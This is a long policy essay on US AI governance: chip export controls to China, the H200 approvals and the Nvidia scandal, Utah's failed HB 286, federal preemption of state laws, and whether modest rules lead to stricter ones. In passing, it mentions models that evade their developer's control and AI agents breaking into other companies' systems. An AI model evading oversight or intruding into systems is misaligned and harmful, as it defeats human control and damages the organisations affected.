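Hawks and pessimists would also use a lead differently. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "sitting this race out is not an option". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, also wanted to keep chips from China's military, but she promised to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" (both in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A lead gives safety researchers more time only if the leader slows down. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, so American companies have used little of their lead this way.

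A deal with Beijing would divide the two camps further. A pessimist might offer China more chips in return for limits on dangerous training that both countries could verify. A hawk would see this as giving away the advantage the controls are meant to protect. Putting the controls into law, as hawks want, would also make them harder for a president to trade away in such a deal.

Limits on American developers are another point of conflict. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, which few hawks could accept. Both camps may favour tracking the location of chips. Hawks want it to catch smugglers, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that tracking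 combined with a central register could also enforce a cap on how much hardware any developer has.

Export law can already restrict an American developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required a licence to provide Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

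In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips. The rule would have suited people who worry about powerful AI spreading anywhere, but some opponents of tight controls fear that such controls push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

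### From the first limits to the H200 decision

The United States first broadly limited exports of AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed slower chips that it could still sell in China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

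US policy changed repeatedly in 2025. In April, the government began requiring a licence for the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China at the time. It lifted that restriction in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell some chips to China if they paid the government 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was itself restricting H20 imports.

In October 2025, the Senate passed an annual defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them. Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and that negotiators removed it from the final bill.

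On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US Treasury taking 25% of each sale. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but can still train large modern models. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling it would slow China's push to develop its own chips without giving up the American lead.

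The Commerce Department put the change into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced default refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips and that an independent U.S. laboratory had tested the exports (Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026)).

### Nearly 880,000 approvals

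By May 2026, the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. The public learned the figures only in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records.

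Lau and colleagues report that no deliveries had taken place by May. The main obstacle was China's economic planning agency, which insisted on approving each purchase and for months approved almost none. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped these shipments.

The approvals could have mattered a great deal. The table compares them with estimates from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which measures computing power in Nvidia H100 equivalents. An H200 counts as about one.

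| Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips in China at the end of 2025 | About 2 million |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| H20s imported legally before the April 2025 restriction | 220,000 |
| Chips approved by May 2026, if all were H200s | 880,000 |
| H200s reported in mainland China by August 2026 | 20,000 |

On these figures, Washington approved more computing power in six months than smugglers had brought in over several years. If all of it had been delivered, China's total computing power would have risen by more than 40%.

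### The Nvidia scandal

In late October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on November 12, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to. China denies the spying allegation, and Jensen Huang says he never believed she was a spy.

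Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established how many of the other 50,000 went to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department investigated the company for suspected smuggling for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026.

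Huang told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. He also said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*). If he is right about both, a seller can follow the rules as it understands them and still supply chips that end up in China.

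### The rule on rented computing

On November 16, the Commerce Department announced an interim rule on overseas data centres, which took effect three days later. Chip sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. If the data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the government will normally assume that the seller knew. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips they designed made at foreign factories.

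It had some effect almost immediately. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million lease of B300 chips, and Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

Oddly, the rule's text doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously said that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to change that.

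### The defence bill

As of early December, three chip measures had a good chance of becoming law through this year's defence bill. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them, and Scott gave the last approval they needed on December 3. Congress hadn't released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress more control over exports.
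- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or another way of monitoring exported AI chips.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If negotiations failed, the United States would impose its own controls on foreign companies. A late change lets those companies service restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

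These bills wouldn't fully undo the H200 decision. Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the first ban would mostly turn his current policy into law. H200 sales could resume unless the administration refused licences or Congress used its new powers to block them.

### What the controls seem to have done

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

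Domestic production hasn't filled the gap. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A leaked transcript is consistent with such a shortage, though DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it is genuine. In it, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's founder tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000.

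Smuggling has weakened the controls, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on indictments and news reports of diverted chips and the other on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells. The result was a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the upper figure is right, most of China's AI computing power was illegal under American rules.

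Much of that uncertainty comes from guessing how many smugglers get caught. Epoch's central guess is that public cases reveal about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Customs records are a separate reason for suspicion, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

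China's leading open models trail the frontier by only months, a much smaller gap than its share of chips would suggest. One explanation is that many advances in AI need little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued past improvements in training methods and found that limiting each developer to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. It concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress in China. The controls could still make it harder to train the largest models or serve many users at once.

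### Why cause is hard to establish

Chinese models lag American ones only slightly, which is consistent with the controls having had either little effect or a large one. Chinese developers may have found ways around a shortage of chips, or their models might have matched or passed American ones without the controls. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how AI in China would have developed without the controls, and no similar country can serve as a comparison.

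Money is another possible cause of the hardware gap. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they might have bought far fewer chips even without export controls. Beijing's restrictions on H20s and H200s also kept chips out of China when Washington was willing to allow their sale. American rules changed often, which gave companies reason to stockpile chips before each new limit and makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single rule.

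Some historical evidence supports export controls, and some counts against them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had a significant effect on Soviet technology. It also cites a study of thirty companies that found no measurable harm to innovation from the recent chip controls, which weakens the argument that American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research.

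Nvidia is probably right that restricting its sales helps Huawei find customers. After the H20 restriction of April 2025, a consultant told Reuters that Huawei's 910C would become the "hardware of choice" for Chinese developers (BusinessLIVE, *Advanced new Huawei AI chip set for mass shipment*, 2025). But Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, partly because of the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment. A government could allow H200 sales and still keep those controls.

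Beijing's response to the H200 offer is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's argument that access to American chips keeps China dependent on them. Many Chinese companies wanted to buy the chips, but their government held back most of the orders and encouraged them to use domestic ones. China seems determined to become self-sufficient whatever the United States sells, although a more reliable American supply might have made that policy harder to sustain.

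Export controls are a gamble for pessimists. The controls probably delay China's largest training runs, but nobody knows by how many months, and the delay helps safety only if American companies use the time for safety work. Optimists who are hawkish on China have a simpler reason to support the controls, because they value keeping chips from China's military even if AI never threatens a catastrophe.

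### An agreement that cost one company billions

Support for chip controls was broad before the scandal. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's June poll found that majorities of both parties favoured controlling AI exports to adversaries. Even so, the administration kept approving H200 sales.

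The money at stake helps explain why. One batch of about 10,000 H100s in Epoch's records cost $250 million, or $25,000 a chip. At that price, the approved chips were worth about $22 billion to Nvidia and AMD, and the government's share would have been $5.5 billion. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat it, which would be less than 0.03% of the $22 billion. Most supporters of controls had no comparable financial reason to fight for them.

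Lobbying alone can't explain the reversal. Some officials apparently believed that selling older chips would slow China's domestic industry, and the administration has been divided about enforcement. But the law made a reversal easy because Congress had left licensing decisions to the executive branch. Nvidia mainly needed to persuade the president and keep Congress from passing a new law.

Support for the controls revived in November because Nvidia became politically toxic, and Republican leaders who had mostly kept quiet about the H200 decision began to call for restrictions. New evidence about the controls played little part, as Epoch had already published its smuggling estimate in April. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* leaves open whether this support will outlast the scandal.

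Nvidia's conduct shows why legislators should be careful about a company's claims about what a rule would cost. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software.

The H200 reversal shows that people can agree on a measure for years without being able to enforce it against the company that bears its cost. Writing the controls into law would help, but perhaps not for long. A version of the AI Overwatch Act that lawmakers circulated in November would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. The version that Eastland described in December guarantees the ban for only 18 months, so Nvidia could be lobbying over its renewal by mid-2028.

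## Cases where agreement broke once the costs were known

Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars from selling H200s to China, so it had good reason to fight the chip controls. Much less money was at stake in Utah's AI Transparency Act, HB 286, which would have cost the state about $208,000 a year and added little to what California already required of companies. The bill still failed within weeks of a unanimous committee vote.

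### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, introduced the bill in January 2026. Its thresholds, safety plans and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents followed California's SB 53. Large developers would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for double back pay, and fines would have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the Better Utah Institute.

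The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) also defines catastrophic risk in terms similar to California's, and includes models that evade their developer's control. Pessimists could therefore support the bill, and so could optimists like Narayanan and Kapoor. On January 27, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) voted 8–0 to recommend it.

On February 12, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter gave no legal grounds, and that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. One source said the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

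The bill then died in the House, although some news accounts say it died in the Senate. The House "circled" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold, on February 5, a week before the letter, according to the log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The letter can't have caused that original delay, but the earlier conversations might have, since they began around the start of the month. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for the bill, told Axios in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the letter created enough confusion to doom it. The White House probably stopped the bill, although we don't know what House leaders would have done otherwise.

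HB 286 might have failed in the Senate even without any letter from Washington. Fiefia also sponsored HB 438, a narrower measure on chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners. House Speaker Mike Schultz said that the House would "for sure" move it forward, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. It passed the House by 68 votes to 1 but lost in the Senate by 15 to 12, according to PolicyRisk's *H.B. 438* (2026), even though the Senate's majority leader co-sponsored it.

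Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin Fiefia politically. He criticised AI industry money during his campaign for the state senate and beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters weigh many things in a primary, so the margin doesn't measure support for HB 286. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah lawmakers are now considering mandatory audits as well, which would make the new bill stricter than the one that failed.

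### The freeze on state AI laws

The White House objected to HB 286 partly because it wants one national standard for AI. OpenAI and many pessimists share that goal. They disagree about what the standard should contain and what should happen to state laws in the meantime.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. No comparable federal rules existed, so the states would have given up their own protections in return for a promise. A Senate Commerce Committee document argued that the freeze would cover nearly everything a modern computer can do, from chatbots to financial risk models.

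States also stood to lose broadband money. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Senator Ted Cruz tied enforcement of the freeze more closely to a federal programme that pays for internet access. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the freeze, calculated that his text put at risk $500 million in new funds and probably the programme's full $42.5 billion. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a large budget bill.

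By the end of the year, its supporters, including Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, were backing another attempt, either in the annual defence bill or by executive order, as S&P Global (2025) reported. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to keep. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says the order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of the broadband money.

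Later proposals asked states to give up less. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), published in January by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, called for temporary preemption of "certain" state laws while Congress worked on a lasting framework. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft with a three-year freeze on state laws and some federal rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia, who later said "Three years is a lifetime in AI," was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who also opposed the freeze.

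Trahan and Obernolte narrowed their plan in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an approach called *floor preemption*. Obernolte has not agreed to this, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Republicans probably would not have supported the bill without a limit on state laws, but Trahan will no longer need their support to pass a bill in the House. She would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

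The drawbacks of a national standard therefore depend on its form. A freeze burdens states and people who want stronger protection, while a floor leaves companies with much of the variation they wanted a national law to remove.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the benefits of preemption comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), he estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the benefit at up to $269 billion.

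| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed productivity gain for AI users | 25% | 15% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total over ten years | $269 billion | $600 billion |

Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He assumes that uniform rules would increase AI use among contractors by 20%. He reasons that because AI makes its users 15% more productive, contractors would become 3% more productive overall and pass on the $39 billion in savings.

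The tax estimate is much larger but much weaker. Wagener takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He works out the gain for each year of the decade and assumes that the government would collect 17.3% of it in tax. But he credits the entire gain to preemption, which is right only if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years while state laws remained in force. He doesn't claim this, writing only that adoption "would likely slow significantly".

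If preemption caused 20% of the gain, the same figure he uses for contractors, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. Even that estimate rests on an assumed effect that nobody has measured, and it leaves out any harm that state laws prevent.

It also isn't much evidence about rules for frontier models. Wagener counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on subjects from deepfakes to government purchasing. A few laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans could account for only a small part of whatever those 131 laws cost.

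### Colorado, the European Union and Britain

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was mainly about discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was the only state law that Trump's executive order named. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act while xAI's request for an injunction was pending. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a lighter replacement.

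The new law takes effect in January 2027. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that businesses must tell people when they use AI in such decisions, and give them an explanation and a chance to appeal if the result is unfavourable. The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The judge's order can't have prompted the new text, because a state working group had already proposed it in March, but the lawsuits may have made legislators keener to adopt it.

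The European Union has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and lending. The European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026, as planned.

Both retreats bear only indirectly on catastrophic risk. The Colorado act would have done little about a model that helps build a biological weapon, so pessimists lost little from that retreat. The two cases are more useful as evidence of timing, because legislators agreed to broad duties well before businesses had to comply, then weakened or delayed them as the date approached. A law on frontier models could be weakened or delayed too, but it would have fewer opponents because it would affect a handful of companies instead of every employer and bank that uses AI.

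Britain's case is harder to interpret. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but the promised bill has not appeared. Ministers may have decided that it would cost too much, or they may have had more urgent things to do. Without a text, nobody can estimate the cost or tell who would have dropped their support.

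### Campaign money

AI money went to both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 elections. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic, says it spent more than $63 million. Its rival Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, spent at least $54 million in favour of light federal rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the crypto industry's main group spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

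At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Those rates are weak evidence of either position's appeal, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who had hardly any record on AI. As of late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

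The two groups spent more than $21 million on one House primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and he lost narrowly. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act, so the campaign did little to weaken it. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, who is hardly neutral because Encode supports AI safety laws, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him.

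Most of this money came too late to explain the cases above. HB 286 stalled four months before the June primaries, and the Senate rejected the freeze a year before them. The public record doesn't show that any legislators changed their votes because they expected hostile spending, though some might have.

### What drove supporters away

| Case | What people agreed on | Cost that became concrete | Who would bear it | What survived |
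|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 286 | Large AI developers should publish safety plans | Defying the White House | Republican legislators | The sponsor's career and his plan to try again |
| National standard | One set of rules would be better than fifty | Losing state laws under a freeze, or uniformity under a floor | States in the first case, companies in the second | An executive order and a disputed bill |
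| Colorado's 2024 act | AI shouldn't discriminate in important decisions | Compliance and two lawsuits | Businesses and the state | Notice, explanations and appeals |

Compliance costs help explain what happened in Colorado but are a poor explanation for Utah. HB 286 applied to the same large companies as SB 53 and imposed many of the same duties, so those companies had already done most of the work. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) predicted a "medium" increase in the regulatory burden and a cost to the state of $54,800 in the first year and $208,000 (about six cents per resident) each year after that. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, in the newsletter modelrepublic, notes that the bill also included a way to align incident reports with federal rules. If cost had been the main problem, the White House could have asked for amendments.

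Matt Schruers of CCIA makes the industry's better argument, that small costs add up when state laws differ. If each of the other 49 states added a tenth of the earlier, deliberately high estimate of $10 million a year for complying with SB 53, the additional cost would be $49 million a year. That would be nearly 10% of revenue for the smallest company in the law's upper group, but only about 0.25% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. This is a reason for states to copy each other's laws closely, as Fiefia did.

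There was also a real dispute about jurisdiction. Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about states writing rules on national security. Fiefia himself now says that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But the jurisdiction dispute doesn't fully explain the White House's position either, because HB 286 contained child safety rules, and Trump had hinted in his executive order that it would spare state laws on that subject, as Mintz (2026) observes. The administration also had no federal transparency law to offer in place of Utah's.

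Party loyalty explains less than one might expect. Republicans both wrote and stopped HB 286, and fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump protesting the pressure on Utah and other states. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis supported an AI bill that passed the state senate, but the Republican speaker of the House refused to bring it to a vote and said he shared the White House's view. The important division in both states was among Republicans, over whether to defy the president. Democrats have also retreated from AI rules, including Polis in Colorado and Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047.

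Some of the agreement may never have been more than verbal. A legislator risks little by voting for a bill in committee before anyone powerful has objected, so eight votes to none is weak evidence of commitment. "A national standard" is even easier to support, since an accelerationist can imagine a law that overrides state rules and a pessimist one that requires audits. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause was similar in that the company made it long before it had to consider stopping. But for some people, the Utah agreement was more than verbal. Fiefia kept campaigning for his bill after the letter, and his fifty colleagues signed a public complaint.

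The accelerationists in the White House would probably have opposed HB 286 however small a burden it imposed. They were never part of the agreement, which is easy to overlook when a poll or a committee shows overwhelming support. Legislators had to choose between whistleblower protection and the president's goodwill, a choice that most voters who want the protection will never face.

Case histories can't show how often agreements break, because people study the ones that did. Two other states passed AI laws in the same months. Connecticut's governor signed a broad law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Illinois legislature voted with support from both parties to require outside audits of frontier developers, although audits cost more than anything in HB 286. Both states have Democratic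 governors, who had less to fear from a White House letter, but two states are too few to separate that explanation from the others. The people involved also rarely publish their private reasons. Utah's next session will be a better comparison than most, because the same sponsor will bring back a similar bill. However, he will be a senator by then, and the session will follow a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

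## Whether modest rules lead to stronger ones

When Doug Fiefia brings his transparency bill back to the Utah legislature, it may also require outside audits. A supporter could see that as progress, and an opponent as a reason to have stopped the first version. People who find a modest rule harmless may oppose it because they expect stricter ones to follow.

A modest rule is a *stepping stone* if it makes a stronger one easier to pass, for example by giving officials experience they will need later. It is a *substitute* if it removes the demand for a stronger one, because voters and legislators think they have dealt with the problem. It is a *ratchet* if lawmakers can tighten it but can't loosen it.

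Pessimists hope that modest rules will lead to stronger ones and fear that they will make stronger ones less likely. If SB 53 persuaded Californians that AI was under control, a pessimist might wish the state had waited for a law that set a safety standard. Optimists expect many worries to prove exaggerated and want to be able to repeal the rules when that happens, so they fear rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen. An accelerationist may even support a disclosure law in the hope that it will prevent a licensing requirement.

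In the invented example of disclosure and licensing, these fears can break an agreement. The legislator who gives the severe world a 10% chance expects a loss of 7.9 with disclosure, 10 with no rule and 20 with licensing. If disclosure has a probability q of leading to licensing, its expected loss rises to 7.9 + 12.1q, and the legislator would prefer no rule once q exceeds about 17%.

The legislator at 50% expects a loss of 35.5 with disclosure, 50 with no rule and 20 with licensing. Suppose that passing disclosure ends any chance of licensing, while voting it down leaves a chance r that licensing passes later. The expected loss from voting it down is then 50 − 30r, which is below the 35.5 expected with disclosure when r is above about 48%.

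Both legislators prefer disclosure to nothing, but either might vote against it. On these numbers, the first would do so if the chance of escalation were at least roughly one in six, while the second would need nearly even odds of getting something stronger instead. The first would tolerate more risk of escalation if the government could repeal licensing as soon as it proved unnecessary, so it matters whether rules are hard to reverse once adopted.

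### Experiments on crowding out

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments on voters, activists and government officials to test whether companies can head off strict environmental laws with modest voluntary programmes. These programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

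This applies fairly well to voluntary promises by AI companies, because there are so few frontier companies that nearly all of them could join. It is weaker evidence about a law like SB 53, which is mandatory.

Six experiments from 2019 come closer to that case because they compared two public policies. One was a carbon tax, and the other was a *nudge*, a gentle measure that enrolled households in a renewable energy plan by default. The first experiment had 201 participants and set the tax at $40 a ton. When the tax was the only policy available, 70% supported it. Support fell to 55% when people could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

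A further experiment tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Adding the green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but adding a nudge about retirement savings left it at about 44%. The modest measure seems to weaken support for the strong one only when both address the same problem. The effect also appeared among alumni of a public policy school, of whom 76% supported the tax if they considered it before the nudge and 59% if they considered the nudge first.

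The size of the effect varied. In two larger comparisons, the drop was about eight percentage points and not statistically significant. In the last experiment, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, while support for the nudge barely changed. A pessimist who backs a disclosure law could therefore say openly that it sets no safety standard without necessarily losing votes for it.

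These results may not apply to AI, for two reasons. A carbon tax takes money from the respondents, which gave them a motive to prefer a painless alternative, but most voters wouldn't pay directly for audits of a few AI companies. The experiments also recorded reactions to a description, and opinions may change after people have lived with a modest rule for three years and seen it fail.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses a theoretical model to show that self-regulation by companies saves administrative costs but leads to delays. In AI, where several generations of models can come out in a year, self-regulation could do harm even if it replaces public rules only temporarily.

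### How climate policies grew stricter

*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) describes how modest policies can lead to stricter ones, using Germany and California as examples. In its framework, governments choose early policies partly to remove barriers to later, stricter ones. One barrier is free-riding, since a government may hesitate to adopt a costly climate policy if it fears that others will benefit without contributing (Legal Planet, *What stands in the way becomes the way*, 2018).

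*Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* describes another mechanism. Most policies that promoted green technology came before direct carbon pricing, and in places such as California and the European Union they built up economic interest groups, such as solar panel companies, that had good reason to support further climate laws.

These case studies cover only places where policy did become stricter, so they can't show how often a first step isn't followed by stricter rules. They do suggest looking for businesses that would profit from stricter AI rules, most obviously auditors. Fathom, which wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, and AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, both praised this year's main federal safety bill in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

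But the comparison with solar power is imperfect, because a solar company sells more when climate rules get stricter, whereas an auditor earns money from any compulsory audit, including an easy one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects that if AI companies pay their auditors and nobody sets detailed rules, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Those auditors would defend the audit requirement but might resist making audits stricter.

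### From disclosure to audits

Several proposals have gone further than SB 53 since California passed it.

| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audits | Federal limit on stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | In force | None | None |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Every year from 2028 | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Split into separate bills | Every six months | Three-year freeze on state laws about developing models |
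| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Required | No new state duties in three areas |
| November 2026 | Representative Trahan's rewrite | Full text unpublished | Required, including for recursive self-improvement | None |

Only one of the four later measures, Illinois's SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), is law. Bullock considers its transparency rules substantially identical to California's. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the California, New York and Illinois laws that requires third-party audits. Virginia took a smaller step by telling officials to study whether independent verification would work.

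Illinois may find it hard to make the audits useful. Its law requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't explicitly let any state agency fill in the details. Bullock thinks no state has the capacity to run such a complex programme for companies based elsewhere, so he doesn't blame the drafting. According to Keith, Matt Schruers of CCIA wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit would measure before they require one.

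California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also concern outside checks. The first deals with independent organisations that would assess AI models, and the second with AI auditors. Legislators introduced both early in 2025, months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so they didn't need its disclosure rules in place before proposing outside checks.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

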